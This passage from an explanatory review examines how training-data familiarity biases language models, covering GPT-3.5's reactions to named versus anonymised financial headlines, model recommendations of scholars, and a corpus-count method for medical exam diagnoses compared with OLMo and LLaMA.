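GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. For headlines from the earlier period, that data could have included what happened next, which should have made the named version more profitable. The anonymous version did better, so Glasserman and Lin conclude that the distraction from general knowledge about the companies outweighed the benefit of hindsight. Only one of the four differences is significant at the 5% level, and one favors the named version.

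Training data about later events can make a model misjudge a headline's immediate effect. When a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for 160 billion dollars, GPT-3.5 classified it as bad news for Allergan, but as good news when the name was removed. Allergan's shares rose 6% immediately. The deal collapsed six months later, and training data about the collapse may have influenced the first answer.

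Glasserman and Lin also describe the model as overconfident when it sees a name. For S&P 500 companies in the earlier period, wrong verdicts that it gave only with the name lost 138 basis points on average, while wrong verdicts that it gave only without the name lost 91. But this compares only the losses. The names led the model to give more verdicts, and the extra ones were right about as often as they were wrong (5.2% of all headlines against 5.0%). The right ones gained 141 basis points.

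GPT-3.5 also gave more verdicts on larger companies. In the later period, the companies it recommended buying had an average market value of 46 billion dollars, and those it recommended betting against averaged 70 billion. The rest averaged 32 billion. Greater familiarity with large companies could explain this, but so could clearer or more important news about them. Running the same comparison on the anonymised headlines would help to separate these explanations.

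Knowledge of a company can help in interpreting news about it, since a new privacy law matters more to a social network than to a supermarket. A general impression that a famous company does well is much less useful. The strategy earns money only by predicting future price changes, and the current share price should already reflect an impression that investors share.

### Recommending and judging scholars

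Prominence is relevant evidence when somebody asks for an expert, because well-known researchers usually know their subject. In their keyword and abstract test, which also serves as a small audit of such recommendations, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 for one senior and one early-career researcher working on the problem described in each abstract. For 41% of the 34 papers, the senior researcher it named was an author, and counting the early-career researcher as well raised the figure by only 12 points. Researchers who were not authors were not necessarily bad recommendations, since they may be just as expert.

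*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) uses a different baseline. It compared the scholars that three models recommended with real data on gender, race and country, and found no significant differences. This is weak evidence about whether the models favor famous scholars, because a model could recommend only the most famous people in every group and still match the real proportions.

An author's record could be a reasonable prior when a reviewer cannot check a result, but the main evidence of a paper's quality is the paper itself. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites earlier work in which models assessing economics papers favoured well-known economists, men and authors from elite institutions. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) can isolate the effect of authority signals because it changes only those signals and keeps the paper's content the same.

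### Diagnoses from word counts

Diagnoses are not named entities, but they appear just as unevenly in a corpus, and favoring a common one is often justified. A doctor who sees a cough should think of a cold before a rare lung disease. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a method using only corpus counts could answer 719 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient and offering five diagnoses.

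GPT-4o picked out five clues from each description, such as symptoms. A simple program then counted how often each diagnosis appeared in a training corpus and how often it appeared together with each clue. Leaving aside a small correction for zero counts, the program scored a diagnosis *d* by

*C*(*d*) × [*C*(*d*, *x*₁)/*C*(*d*)] × … × [*C*(*d*, *x*₅)/*C*(*d*)]

where *C*(*d*) is the number of mentions of the diagnosis and *C*(*d*, *x*) the number of times it occurs with clue *x*. The first factor acts as the prior and the others as the likelihoods.

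Suppose the corpus mentions diagnosis A a million times, 1,000 of them with each clue, and diagnosis B 10,000 times, 100 of them with each clue. The prior favours A by 100 to 1. But each clue is ten times as common among the mentions of B, so five clues favour B by 100,000 to 1, and the combined odds favour B by 1,000 to 1. The program therefore doesn't test the frequency heuristic, which would always choose A.

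The table compares the program with a language model trained on the same corpus. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Corpus | Program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | 44.1% (OLMo, 7 billion parameters) |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | 47.0% (LLaMA, 65 billion parameters) |

Models can get similar scores while working in different ways. On Dolma, the program and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of questions. If their successes were unrelated, the figure would be 0.467 × 0.441, or 20.6%. The correlation between their right answers is only about 0.17, and some of that may come from questions that are easy by any method. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that OLMo was doing something other than adding up frequencies. Neither model was among the best at medical questions.

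The program also becomes overconfident when clues overlap. Its formula treats clues as independent, but some, such as fever and chills, tend to occur together, so the program counts much the same evidence twice. After the researchers converted its scores into probabilities, it gave its top answer a probability above 99% on about a quarter of the questions, but was right on 59% of those.

Mention counts are also an imperfect prior for disease, because people can write more about a rare but dramatic condition than about a common and dull one. Conditions also need not appear in exam questions as often as they do in a clinic.
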